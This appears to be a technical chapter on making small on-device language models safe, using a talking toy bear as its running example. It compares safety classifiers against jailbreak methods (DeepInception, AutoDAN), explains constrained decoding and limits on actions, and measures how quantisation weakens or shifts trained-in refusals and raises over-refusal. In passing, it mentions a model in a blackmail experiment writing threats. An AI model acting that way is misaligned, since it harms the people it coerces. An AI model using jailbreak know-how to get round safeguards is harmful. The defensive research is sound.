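The researchers then put the classifier in front of seven quantised models of about 1.9 to 3.8 billion parameters. They used harmful instructions from two public sets, either unchanged or rewritten with one of two jailbreak methods. DeepInception wraps the request in a story within a story, and AutoDAN searches automatically for wording that gets past a model's training. The table shows the share of unsafe replies with and without the classifier on the larger set, which has 120 instructions.

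| Main model | Direct request | DeepInception | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 84.2% → 3.3% | 95.0% → 0% | 95.8% → 17.5% |
| InternLM-2.5 | 97.5% → 2.5% | 96.7% → 0% | 96.7% → 18.3% |
| Gemma-2 | 5.0% → 0.8% | 89.2% → 0% | 24.2% → 7.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 5.8% → 0% | 52.5% → 0% | 22.5% → 1.7% |
| Llama-3.2 | 2.5% → 0.8% | 14.2% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

On average, the classifier reduced unsafe replies by at least 87%. The check usually took about 135 milliseconds on three phones, including a 2021 Samsung S21, a delay that a user would hardly notice. A few prompts took up to 480 milliseconds on a Pixel 8.

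The 87% reduction is less impressive than it sounds because the scoring counted only refusals as safe, so a classifier that blocked every request would have achieved a 100% reduction. Both test sets contain only harmful instructions, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. The only evidence on false alarms comes from the held-out prompts, which GPT-4o wrote in the same way as the training data.

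The perfect result against DeepInception needs particular caution. The classifier may have recognised the harmful request inside the story, or it may have learned to reject elaborate fiction. The second would be a serious fault in a toy that tells stories, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. (How small classifiers do on unfamiliar requests is a later subject.)

### Shrinking Llama Guard

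Meta had already made a generative classifier fit on a phone. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4*, started from Llama 3.2 1B, which takes up about 2.8 GB on a phone at 16 bits per weight, and reduced it to 440 MB:

1. They removed the parts that contributed least. They cut 4 of the model's 16 layers after measuring how little each one changed the numbers passing through it, and narrowed the rest. This left 1.1 billion parameters and 2.1 GB.
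2. They quantised most of the weights to 4 bits, which brought the model down to 0.9 GB. They simulated the rounding during training so that the model could adapt to it. Quantising the table that turns tokens into numbers reduced the size to 0.5 GB.
3. They shrank the output layer. A chat model needs a score for each of about 128,000 tokens, but this classifier only ever writes 20, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the category numbers. Removing the rest saved another 131 MB.

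To recover lost accuracy, they trained the small model to imitate the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. This added 1.3 points to its F1 score, a common measure for classifiers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of blocked items that really were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier caught.

On Meta's own English test, the compressed classifier had an F1 of 90.4% and a false alarm rate of 8.4%, slightly better than the uncompressed 1B version. The 8B model did better still, with an F1 of 93.9% and a false alarm rate of 4.0%. Compression made the classifier worse in some other languages, including German, where the false alarm rate rose from 6% to 13.5%.

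On a Motorola Razr phone, the classifier took up to 2.5 seconds to begin outputting its verdict, which is a long delay to add to every turn of a conversation. LiteLMGuard took 135 milliseconds.

### Compact classifiers of 2025 and 2026

The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters and covers 119 languages and dialects. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a "controversial" label for cases on which reasonable policies differ. Strict mode treats these cases as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports an average F1 of 88.1% for classifying requests across seven English tests, higher than the scores of classifiers more than ten times its size.

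That average uses whichever mode scored better on each test. A developer has to choose one mode, and either one averages about 84.7%, slightly below the two best 7-billion-parameter competitors, at 85.8% and 87.0%. On replies, the choice of mode makes little difference, and the small model leads those competitors with about 82%.

Some newer classifiers save time by not writing out a verdict. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a 0.3-billion-parameter model that produces all its labels in one pass. The model came within 1.7 points of the best average F1 on requests and was up to 16.6 times faster than the generative classifiers in the comparison. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) uses a small model to turn a request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then applies a simple statistical classifier to them. The two steps take about 38 milliseconds in total, although the slowest 1% of requests take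 around 0.3 seconds. The system catches more than 94.7% of unsafe requests.

Reasoning before the verdict improves accuracy but is slow if the model has to write it out. *RealGuard* (2026) keeps the reasoning in the model's internal activations. At 8 billion parameters, it took 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for a classifier that writes out its reasoning, and raised F1 on requests from 81.0% to 82.8%. Both ran on hardware fast enough for an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard to answer in 29 milliseconds, so these times are a poor guide to speed on a phone.

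*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) offers a 0.8-billion-parameter classifier for devices, with a 4-billion-parameter version that can recheck uncertain cases. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is built only to spot attempts to override a model's instructions. IBM's Granite Guardian is an open alternative to Llama Guard, but da Cruz Filho and colleagues decided its harm categories were too different for a fair comparison with their own models.

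Scores from different tests aren't comparable. Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 93.9% on Meta's English test, an average of 79.4% across the Qwen team's tests of requests, and 68.8% in *RealGuard*. A developer choosing a classifier would learn more from a few hundred of the product's own conversations than from any of these figures.

Judging actions takes much more computation than judging text. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes a classifier for agents that operate a phone by reading its screen. On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite processor, a version with 1.6 billion parameters typically took 5.6 seconds and used 1.1 GB of memory for each check, and a 2-billion-parameter version took 4.7 seconds and used over 3.6 GB. Sending the same check to Google's hosted Gemini 3.8 Flash took 5.1 seconds, about as long as running it locally.

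### Enforcing a scope that the main model ignores

A classifier can also keep an assistant within its intended scope. Chua and colleagues built one that takes the system prompt and the user's request as input and estimates the probability that the request is off-topic. Developers can therefore change the scope by editing the system prompt, without retraining the classifier. Software then enforces that scope, even if the main model would have ignored it.

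GPT-4o generated the training data, which contains more than 2 million pairs of a system prompt and a request. In half of the pairs, the request is off-topic. The researchers trained two encoders on a small part of this data. One, built on a 33-million-parameter model, processes the prompt and request separately before comparing them. The other processes them as a single text.

| Method | Precision | Off-topic requests caught |
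|---|---|---|
| Encoder reading both texts together | 99% | 99% |
| 33-million-parameter encoder reading them separately | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o told to refuse off-topic requests | 94% | 97% |
| Untrained comparison of meaning | 97% | 42% |

The last row shows that measuring how similar two texts are in meaning isn't enough. A question that a banking assistant should answer may have little in common with the description of the assistant's duties, so the classifier has to learn what counts as relevant.

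The 33-million-parameter version also flagged 99% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, without being trained to detect harm. The researchers paired each request with a random system prompt, and a request for help with a weapon is off-topic for almost any assistant. The model takes 27 milliseconds per request on a data-centre graphics card. The researchers did not time it on a phone, but an encoder of that size should run comfortably on one.

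GPT-4o wrote both the training and test requests, which makes high scores easier to achieve. The classifier also processes each request without the surrounding conversation. Nobody has tested it on the disguised questions from OffTopicEval, which got past most small models.

Chua and colleagues point out that "off-topic" means little when the system prompt allows almost any subject. This classifier therefore suits an assistant for a bank or an oven better than it suits the bear.

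### When harmful requests are rare

The bear's checker blocked more safe replies than unsafe ones, even though 1 reply in 50 was unsafe. Harmful requests may be much rarer than that in real use, but most classifier tests contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones, or more. Suppose a product receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests with a false alarm rate of 2%. It would flag 90 harmful requests and about 2,000 harmless ones.

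| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 harmless requests | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Of the 2,088 blocked requests, 1,998 are harmless, so about 96% of blocks are mistakes. The classifier's F1 is 8% on this traffic, but it would be 94% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

da Cruz Filho and colleagues report that over 98% of what their classifiers blocked was harmful, but their test had nearly ten harmful requests for every harmless one. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, their half-billion-parameter model would make about 71 correct blocks and 3,800 wrong ones. The true number of wrong blocks would probably be lower, since they chose harmless requests that were easy to mistake for harmful ones. The uncertainty about LiteLMGuard's positive class also matters more at this scale. Depending on which reading is right, it would wrongly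 block about 1,600 or 2,900 of the 99,900 harmless requests.

If the bell-curve model from the earlier section holds, the classifier in the example has a d′ of 3.3. Raising its threshold until the false alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.1% would cut wrong blocks from 1,998 to about 100, but the classifier would then catch only 60 of the 100 harmful requests.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Blocking makes sense when

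probability of harm ÷ probability of no harm > cost of a wrong block ÷ cost of a miss

A classifier's score misstates the probability that a request is harmful if the share of harmful items in its training data differs from the share in real use. If half the training items were harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item from the same mix is harmful. When only 1 in 1,000 real requests is harmful, those odds shrink by a factor of 999, so a request with that score has less than a 1% chance of being harmful.

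If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong block, the right threshold in this example is about 0.91, not the usual 0.5. Chua and colleagues report that their agency's developers typically choose between 0.4 and 0.6. That range may suit them because off-topic requests are probably far more common than harmful ones.

A manufacturer can also make wrong blocks less disruptive. If the bear responds to a flagged request by starting a gentler story instead of refusing, the child may not notice, and a low threshold for flagging becomes tolerable. An assistant can't redirect an adult who asks a medical question as easily.

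### The memory a classifier takes

A classifier has to share the device's memory with the main model, which takes up about 500 MB in the bear.

| Classifier | Memory for the weights | Compared with the bear's model |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard's ELECTRA | about 30 MB (formula, at 16 bits) | 6% |
| Off-topic encoder, 33 million parameters | about 66 MB (formula, at 16 bits) | 13% |
| DistilBERT | about 130 MB (formula, at 16 bits) | 26% |
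| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | about 300 MB (formula, at 4 bits) | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 440 MB | 88% |

The encoders fit easily, and the bear could run one on requests and another on replies. The generative classifiers are a harder choice. Llama Guard needs 440 MB, which at 4 bits per weight could instead hold another 0.9 billion parameters, bringing the main model to nearly 2 billion.

A larger main model would probably tell better stories, but it might not follow its system prompt any more reliably. In OffTopicEval, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused fewer off-topic questions than the 0.6-billion-parameter one. If the manufacturer wants to use the extra memory to make the bear safer, a classifier is probably a better choice than a larger model.

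## The case for limiting what the model can say and do

System prompts, safety training and classifiers make a harmful reply less likely, but not impossible. Each relies on a model to judge text correctly, and small models often judge it badly. Ordinary software can restrict what the device says without relying on that judgement. If the toy bear can only speak sentences that its manufacturer wrote, and none of them describes a stabbing, it will never describe one, whatever its model outputs.

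As with a system prompt, a parent can read a list of permitted sentences, and the manufacturer can edit it without retraining the model. But the model may not follow a prompt, whereas it can't output a sentence that isn't on the list. An older brother who spends all afternoon trying to get a forbidden sentence has zero chance of success on every attempt.

### Constrained decoding

The grammar that keeps a model's output in valid JSON is an example of constrained decoding. Before the model produces each token, the software works out which tokens the rules allow. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

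new probability of an allowed token = its old probability ÷ total old probability of all allowed tokens

Suppose the bear's software must determine whether a child wants a pirate, forest or space story. It prompts the model to answer in one word.

| Next token | Model's probability | After constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 55% | 0% |
| pirate | 30% | 75% |
| forest | 6% | 15% |
| space | 4% | 10% |
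| Anything else | 5% | 0% |

The allowed tokens' probabilities add up to 40%, so the software divides each by 0.4. Without the constraint, the model would probably have started a sentence with "Sure", which a program that accepts only one of three words couldn't use.

Longer outputs work the same way, with a new set of allowed tokens at each step. This can distort the model's choice, because the software checks whether a token can start a permitted reply but not how likely the model is to finish that reply. Suppose the only permitted replies are "Yes, let's play" and "I can't do that". The model gives "Yes" a probability of 30% and "I" 70%, because its most likely reply is "I love pirates!" Once the software has picked "I", the only permitted next word is "can't", which had a probability of only 2%. The bear therefore refuses 70% of the time. It should refuse only about 4% of the time, because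 the model gave the refusal a 1.4% chance (0.7 × 0.02) and "Yes" a 30% chance. A developer can avoid the problem by having the model choose between one-token labels, such as A and B.

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of the output. Apple calls its version guided generation and promises "strong guarantees" that the output will match a structure the developer defines. But the content can still be false or unwise. If a medicine app requires a whole number for the dose, 500 is as valid as 5. Limiting the field to 5 or 10 rules out 500, but the model can still choose 10 for a patient who needs 5. And if the bear's format includes an unrestricted story field, the model can describe a stabbing there and still produce valid JSON.

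Sometimes the model can't produce the required structure. The app then gets an error, according to *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, a discussion on Apple's developer site, so it needs a fallback reply. The discussion also gives the model's context window as about 4,000 tokens. A list of 300 replies averaging 12 tokens each would use 3,600, leaving about 400 for everything else, so a developer with a long list would need the model to choose a topic first and then a reply.

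### Fixed replies and routing

With a fixed, numbered list of replies, the model outputs only a number, and the software speaks the matching sentence. People can check every sentence before the product goes on sale.

A sentence that is harmless on its own can be dangerous as an answer. "What a great idea!" is a fine reply to a child who wants to build a sandcastle, but not to one who wants to climb out of the window. Reviewers therefore have to consider each reply as an answer to the worst question a child might ask, and remove any that could sound like permission.

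A less restrictive design uses the model as a router, which identifies the type of request and passes it to an ordinary program. If someone asks a kitchen speaker how long to boil an egg, the model classifies the question as one about cooking times and the program looks up the answer, so the model has no chance to invent a number.

Small models can be good at routing, as Gemma 4 E2B was in the query-sorting tests described earlier. Constrained decoding would prevent the format errors that hurt some other models in those tests. It can't fix poor judgement, and Gemma 3 1B, which is the size of the bear's model, failed to reject most of the queries it should have. But if every destination is safe, a routing mistake does less harm than a safety classifier's miss, because the child just gets a song instead of a riddle.

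### Permissions and physical limits

To send a message or unlock a door, a language model writes a request that names the action and its details, and ordinary code carries it out. Constrained decoding can ensure that the request has the right format, but a correctly formatted request could still be to send $5,000 to a stranger. The code therefore needs its own rules about what to allow.

The simplest rule is to leave out actions that the product doesn't need. An assistant that summarises email doesn't need to send it. If the model in the blackmail experiment had only been able to save drafts, a person would have had to send its threats. The same limit helps when a web page or an email contains hidden instructions, because the model can't carry out an action that the software doesn't offer.

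The software can ask the user to confirm riskier actions that the product needs. The confirmation should show the recipient and amount from the actual request, because the model's summary of it may be wrong. People who see too many confirmations start to approve them without reading, so developers should ask only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

Appliances can also have hard limits in their controllers, the small chips that operate the hardware. An oven's controller might keep every requested temperature between 30 and 250 degrees:

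temperature used = min(max(temperature requested, 30), 250)

If the model requests 900 degrees, the controller heats the oven only to 250. That may still ruin the food, and 250 degrees for twelve hours could start a fire, so the controller needs a time limit too. A thermal fuse, which cuts the power when the oven gets too hot, adds protection even if the owner has replaced all the software.

### Handing over hard cases

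A device with an internet connection can pass difficult requests to a larger model or a person. Apple suggests that developers use either its server-based Private Cloud Compute or another company's model for tasks that need more reasoning or a longer context. A larger model is likely to give better answers, and a server can run filters that would not fit on a phone.

Handing messages over reduces privacy, since whatever the device hands over leaves the user's control. Even if a device hands over only 2% of messages, someone who sends it 40 a day has a 55% chance that at least one leaves the device that day (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Hard cases are also often the most private, such as a health worry or trouble at home. The app can ask permission each time, but then some people will refuse help they need.

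A hand-over also depends on detecting that a case is hard. A small model that is confidently wrong about a drug dose is unlikely to pass the question on. A fixed rule, such as handing over every message that mentions medicine, doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but it sends more private text to the server.

The bear has no network connection, so it can only suggest that the child find a grown-up, which doesn't reduce the child's privacy. A connected toy could alert a parent's phone, but the parent would be the wrong person to tell if the child had said that parent was hurting them.

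### What Apple, Google and Microsoft provide

Many developers use a model that comes with the operating system or browser, which saves them from supplying their own. The drawback is that "you don't really get a say in what it knows" (O'Reilly, 2026, *Running golf swing analysis on an Android device*). Developers also inherit the platform's safeguards.

| Platform | Who can call the model | Platform's safeguards | Left to the developer |
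|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models framework | Apps on devices that support Apple Intelligence | Built-in guardrails, guided generation | Instructions, input controls, testing |
| Chrome's Prompt API | Websites with a secure connection, after the user interacts with the page | Conditions on access, a policy on prohibited uses | Following the policy, any filter suited to the site's users |
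| Microsoft's Phi Silica | Windows apps with an unlock token, except in China | Filters on prompts and replies | Strictness of the filters |

Apple's guardrails can block harmless text. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer reports that the guardrails stopped an iOS 27 app from processing an ordinary sporting name. Apple has a more permissive setting for plain-text replies, and the developer asked whether guided generation could use it too. The developer also suggested having the model output only a display type and a verified ID, such as a player card for player 12, and letting the app fill in the facts. The model could then not invent a player's statistics, though it could still pick the wrong player. One complaint doesn't show how common such blocks are, but an app that uses guided generation still has to handle them.

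WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, a third-party summary of a 2025 Apple talk, lists the guardrails as one layer of safety alongside the developer's instructions and controls on user input. Controlling input can be as simple as replacing the text box with a menu.

Google makes Gemini Nano available to Android apps through the ML Kit toolkit and to websites through Chrome's Prompt API. According to Google's *The Prompt API*, a computer running the model in Chrome needs a graphics card with more than 4 GB of memory, or 16 GB of main memory and at least four processor cores. Developers have to acknowledge Google's policy on prohibited uses, but the policy alone doesn't block those uses.

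The security firm TrendAI considers access to Chrome's on-device model too loose. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* reports that Chrome installs the 4.27 GB model on suitable desktop computers without asking. Any website with a secure (HTTPS) connection can then run it, with no consent prompt, usage indicator or rate limit.

Google's documentation is largely consistent with this finding but adds a condition. Chrome downloads the model when a website first uses the API, and the site must check for "user activation", meaning the user has recently clicked or typed on the page. MDN's *Prompt API*, a reference page for web developers, gives the same condition for starting a session with the model. According to *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, every site shares the same copy after the download.

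A website can't start using the model in a tab that the user has never touched. But a click on a menu is enough, even though clicking on a menu doesn't mean agreeing to run a language model. MDN also describes a setting that blocks the model on a page, but the website controls it, so it doesn't protect users from a site they distrust. Two browser vendors oppose the specification.

Microsoft controls access more tightly. Apps that use Phi Silica, its small language model for Windows, need a registered identity in Windows and an unlock token, which Microsoft issues on request. Developers can avoid the token by using experimental releases, as Microsoft's *Windows AI API troubleshooting* recommends. Microsoft designed the model for Copilot+ PCs, which have a dedicated AI chip, but also describes running it on the graphics cards of other PCs.

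By default, Microsoft filters potentially harmful content out of both prompts and replies. Developers can change how severe content must be before the filter blocks it. For example, a children's app might use a stricter setting for violence than an app for crime writers.

Filters like these cover general kinds of harm, so developers who use a platform's model still have to enforce their app's own rules themselves.

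### A scam detector that can only give warnings

AntiScam Pango, an Android app from Google DeepMind and GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, shows how narrow a model's role can be. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) announced the project in October. The app uses small Gemma models that run on the phone and send no data to the cloud. It came out in early November and analyses message notifications from services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, according to *GovTech's new AntiScam Pango app analyses notifications to flag suspicious conversations* (Wong, 2026).

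Siew (2026) explains in *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams* that the anti-scam tool runs on the phone because cloud scanners can't read encrypted messages. The developers trained it on local scams, including those in which people pose as banks and public institutions.

Punto Informatico's *Google crea AI anti-truffa che analizza i messaggi sullo smartphone* describes a scam detector that works in two stages. To save power, a lightweight program first checks incoming messages for suspicious signs. If it finds any, a specialised Gemma model checks more of the conversation for manipulation. A fake recruiter, for example, might chat normally for days before asking for a fee, so no single early message would reveal the scam. If the model detects a likely scam, the phone shows a warning.

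This design limits the damage a hostile user can do. The scammer writes the messages the model reads, and could include text meant to fool it. But the model can't reply, send money or reveal anything, so the scammer can at most prevent a warning. The victim is then no worse off than without the app, unless she has come to rely on it.

How well the app works is uncertain. The Thai news site posttoday (2026) gives the app's accuracy as 89% without defining the term. If 89% of its warnings are correct, that is a good result. If it labels 89% of both scams and ordinary conversations correctly, most of its warnings could be wrong. For example, if 100 out of 10,000 conversations were scams, it would give 89 correct warnings and 1,089 false ones.

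A false warning takes only a moment of the user's time, whereas a wrongly blocked message might have been important. But GovTech's *How Jian Ming is tackling scams at their roots*, about the agency's wider anti-scam work, warns that too many false positives erode trust, while too much caution in flagging lets real scams through. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes a similar choice in the company's own messaging app, where users can dismiss the scam warning.

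The app also misses some conversations altogether. According to Radar Digital's *AntiScam Pango* (2026), it depends on notifications and mainly recognises English. It cannot analyse a message that produces no notification.

### The bear with restricted replies

In the unrestricted version of the bear, the model can generate any reply, and a checker screens each draft. At the rates assumed earlier, a child who hears 100 replies a day would hear about two unsafe ones a week, and the checker would interrupt harmless play about five times a day.

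The restricted version works like this:

1. Speech-recognition software turns the child's words into text.
2. The model chooses one of seven labels: story, song, riddle, game, bedtime, needs a grown-up, or unclear. Constrained decoding rules out any other output.
3. For a story, the model also chooses one item from each of four lists: 12 heroes, 10 places, 15 problems and 12 endings.
4. The software puts those items into sentences that a person wrote, and the bear speaks them.

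The lists contain only 49 items but can produce 21,600 stories (12 × 10 × 15 × 12), more than anyone will read. Two harmless items can make a bad combination, such as a game of hide-and-seek and a washing machine, but there are only 894 possible pairs, which one person could check in a day at 30 seconds each. A problem that needs three particular items together could still get through.

| Situation | Free conversation | Restricted replies |
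|---|---|---|
| The child asks for a pirate story | A new story that may include a stabbing | A story about a lost map or a missing hat |
| The conversation turns to where people live | The bear probably won't ask for an address, but it could | No sentence asks for an address |
| The older brother makes ten attempts to get an unsafe reply | About an 80% chance that one succeeds | No unsafe sentence to find |
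| The child asks whether penguins have knees | An answer, possibly wrong | A suggestion to ask a grown-up |
| The child says she is hurt | Anything from good advice to a joke | The right fixed reply, or a song if the model picks the wrong label |

The restricted bear may make more mistakes than the unrestricted one. If its model picks the wrong label one time in ten, the child gets about ten wrong replies a day. Usually she will just hear a song when she wanted a riddle, but a song is a bad response if she is hurt. The manufacturer could add a simple word search that overrides the model when she says words such as "hurt" or "bleeding". False alarms would matter little, because the bear would only suggest finding a grown-up.

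A model that only chooses from lists doesn't need to write well, so the manufacturer could test whether a small encoder, like those used as safety classifiers, chooses as accurately. If it does, the manufacturer could replace the half-gigabyte model with an encoder about a quarter of the size.

### Whether the limits defeat the purpose

One objection to these limits is that they remove the reason for using a language model if the manufacturer chose it so that the toy bear could talk about anything. A child who asks for a story about her cat flying to the moon won't want one about a pirate's hat, and toys have played recorded sentences for decades without a language model.

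Limiting a language model's replies doesn't remove all the benefit of using one, because the model can still interpret unpredictable requests. Older talking toys played a sentence when a child pressed a button or said a particular phrase, whereas the restricted bear can recognise a request for a story however the child words it. An oven could turn "a small chicken, and we're eating at seven" into a temperature and a start time without writing a sentence. The scam detector depends entirely on interpreting what people write.

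Stories written in advance can restore some of the lost variety. A large model could write 20,000 of them, and people could check them before the toy goes on sale. At about 1,000 characters each, they would take up 20 MB. One person spending a minute on each story would finish in about eight weeks, which is affordable for a toy that sells well. The stories would probably be better than anything a 1-billion-parameter model could make up, but none would feature the child's cat. The software could leave a gap for the cat's name, but it would then say whatever the older brother entered as the name.

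Restricting a small model also loses less useful output than restricting a large one, because small models are weaker at open-ended work. WWDC Notes describes Apple's on-device model as best for simple tasks and unsuitable for facts, mathematics or programming. O'Reilly found that Gemma 4 E4B gave fairly generic advice about golf swings, and retrained it for that one task.

The objection is much stronger for products whose purpose is to write, such as translators, tutors and companions, because no list of replies could do their work. Their developers can still restrict actions and hand over some hard cases, but they have to rely on prompts, training and classifiers to control what the model writes. The bear's manufacturer, by contrast, can choose whether to let the bear talk about anything. If it did, each child would get about two unsafe replies a week at the rates assumed here.

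## Whether trained-in refusals survive compression, modification and hostile users

If the manufacturer lets the toy bear talk about anything, the bear's safety depends partly on its trained-in refusals. Model makers usually test these on the original 16-bit model, using requests written in advance. But the bear runs a 4-bit copy, the older brother adapts his requests to its replies, and its owner can retrain it. Each of these differences could change the refusal rate from the one measured on the original.

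### How rounding can change a refusal

Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited set of values, 16 at 4 bits and 256 at 8 bits. If a group of weights runs from −0.30 to 0.30, the permitted values at 4 bits are 0.04 apart, so a weight of 0.11 becomes 0.10. At 8 bits, the gaps are 17 times narrower and the rounding errors are proportionally smaller.

Errors this small rarely change an easy choice. If a model gives the right answer to an exam question a probability of 90%, rounding might lower that to 87%, and the model still answers correctly. But in response to a harmful request, a model might give "Sorry" a probability of 51% and "Sure" 49%. A shift of two points makes "Sure" the more likely first word, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from it. The same errors would barely change an exam score averaged over thousands of easier choices.

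Compression can also turn unsafe replies into safe ones. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared compressed copies of three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with the originals. At 8 bits, a judge model's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the replies to harmful requests. But the overall rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, because about as many replies became safe as became unsafe. One newly unsafe reply is therefore weak evidence that compression has made a model less safe overall.

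Compression to 4 bits changed two of the three models, in opposite directions. On a test of how often a model continues a reply that has already begun to comply, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Llama 3.2 3B's rate of compliance with jailbreaks fell 10.3 points from 45.0%. But it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so compression had not made it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

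Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have done this, by scaling the rounding error up, down and backwards:

new weights = original weights + a × rounding error

Setting a to 1 gives the real 4-bit copy, and setting it to −1 reverses every rounding error. In both models, the shift grew roughly in proportion to a, and the estimated shift changed sign when the errors were reversed. Shuffled errors and random noise of the same size caused almost no change on average. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which can't be determined from the number of bits. With errors at half their real size, Llama's predictions on ordinary text were almost unchanged, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was already 5.8 points lower.

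### How much safety compression costs

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger losses on older models. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe replies to 0.3% of harmful requests before compression. The table shows the rates afterwards.

| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 10.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
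| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% |
| With the Q-resafe patch | 1.6% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 12.4% |

Rounding probably isn't the main cause of the losses at 8 bits, because QLoRA did almost as much damage at 8 bits as at 4. LLM-QAT, AQLM and QLoRA also train the model on new text as they compress it, and harmless training text can weaken refusals, as Budathoki and colleagues found with distillation. When the training text included harmful material, these three methods had rates of 71% to 85% at 4 bits. A manufacturer that downloads a ready-made compressed model may not know what text was used during compression.

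AWQ does no such training, but one figure reported for it is misleading. Chen and colleagues also report a 4-bit unsafe-reply rate of 42.4% for AWQ, against 0.3% for the original model. But they changed the token sampling settings for the AWQ test, and the uncompressed model gave unsafe replies 25.1% of the time under those same settings, so the rise from compression is about 17 points rather than 42.

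Their patch, Q-resafe, uses the original model to repair the compressed one:

1. Both models answer the same prompts. Each original reply becomes the preferred example and each compressed reply the rejected one.
2. The software scores every weight by how strongly it affects the model's predictions, and selects the top 60%.
3. Preference training adjusts only the selected weights, and the software rounds the changes to the same low-bit format. It repeats the selection every 1,000 steps.

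The choice of weights mostly saves time. Ordinary preference training on the same pairs made a QLoRA model just as safe (2.4% unsafe replies) but took 3.8 hours of computing instead of 1.2. Most of the safety improvement seems to come from the pairs, which is convenient for a manufacturer because anyone with both versions of a model can produce them. Chen and colleagues checked that the patched models stayed generally helpful, but their main results don't include refusals of harmless requests, which preference training can also increase.

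A different repair, used for AWQ, keeps the most important weights at 16 bits and rounds only the rest. It brought the unsafe rate close to the original model's. But if 60% of the weights stay at 16 bits, the model averages 11.2 bits per weight, which makes it nearly three times the size of a 4-bit copy and too large for many of the devices that needed a compressed model.

### The same model, compressed differently

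Later studies of smaller, newer models found anything from no loss of refusals to a collapse. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 versions of six models. Ten versions refused harmful requests less often than the originals, by 11 to 68 percentage points, although their text quality scores stayed about level or rose. Seven of the ten were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods for making 4-bit models. Refusal rates for versions in GGUF, the format that many local apps use, changed by less than 3 points at 4 to 8 bits, as scored by a judge model, and by up to 16 points at 2 bits.

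Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied eight models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, a range that includes the bear's model. They corrected automatic labels with judgements from two people. A 4-bit format called NF4 raised harmful compliance from 28.0% to 30.6% on average, and an 8-bit format did not raise it. Counting only refusal phrases would have shown a larger drop in refusals, of 4.7 points. About 1.1 points of that were refusals in unfamiliar wording, and another 1.0 were replies that neither refused nor helped. The corrected estimate assumes that the automatic labels are equally reliable before and after compression, and an error of 2.6 points in that assumption would erase the rise.

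Individual models also varied widely around the average. By the phrase count, the refusal rate for harmful requests at 4 bits fell by 18.5 points in SmolLM2 1.7B, 6.2 points in Gemma 3 1B and only 0.4 points in Llama 3.2 1B. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 22.4 points in one small Qwen model and fell by 15.2 points in another.

The results for Llama 3.2 are the clearest evidence that "4-bit" is too vague a description for a safety test.

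| Model | 4-bit format | Change from the original | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | 68.2 points fewer refusals | Kadadekar |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | 61.8 points fewer refusals | Kadadekar |
| Llama 3.2 1B | NF4 | 0.4 points fewer refusals | Abbas and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | 22.7 points fewer refusals | Kadadekar |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | no clear change in compliance with jailbreaks | Kaya |
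| Llama 3.2 3B | default of Apple's MLX software | 10.3 points less compliance with jailbreaks | Kaya |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GGUF, Q4_K_M | no clear change in compliance with jailbreaks | Kaya |

The researchers used different requests and judges, which explains some of the spread but hardly a gap of more than 60 points on the 1B model. Even two AWQ copies of the same 3B model gave different results.

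Quantisation often does little harm to trained-in refusals. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), four of five methods changed Gemma 7B's rate of unsafe replies by less than one percentage point, while the fifth left almost none of the model's output usable. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that refusal rates for medical requests ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across five uncompressed models, a wider spread than any change caused by quantisation.

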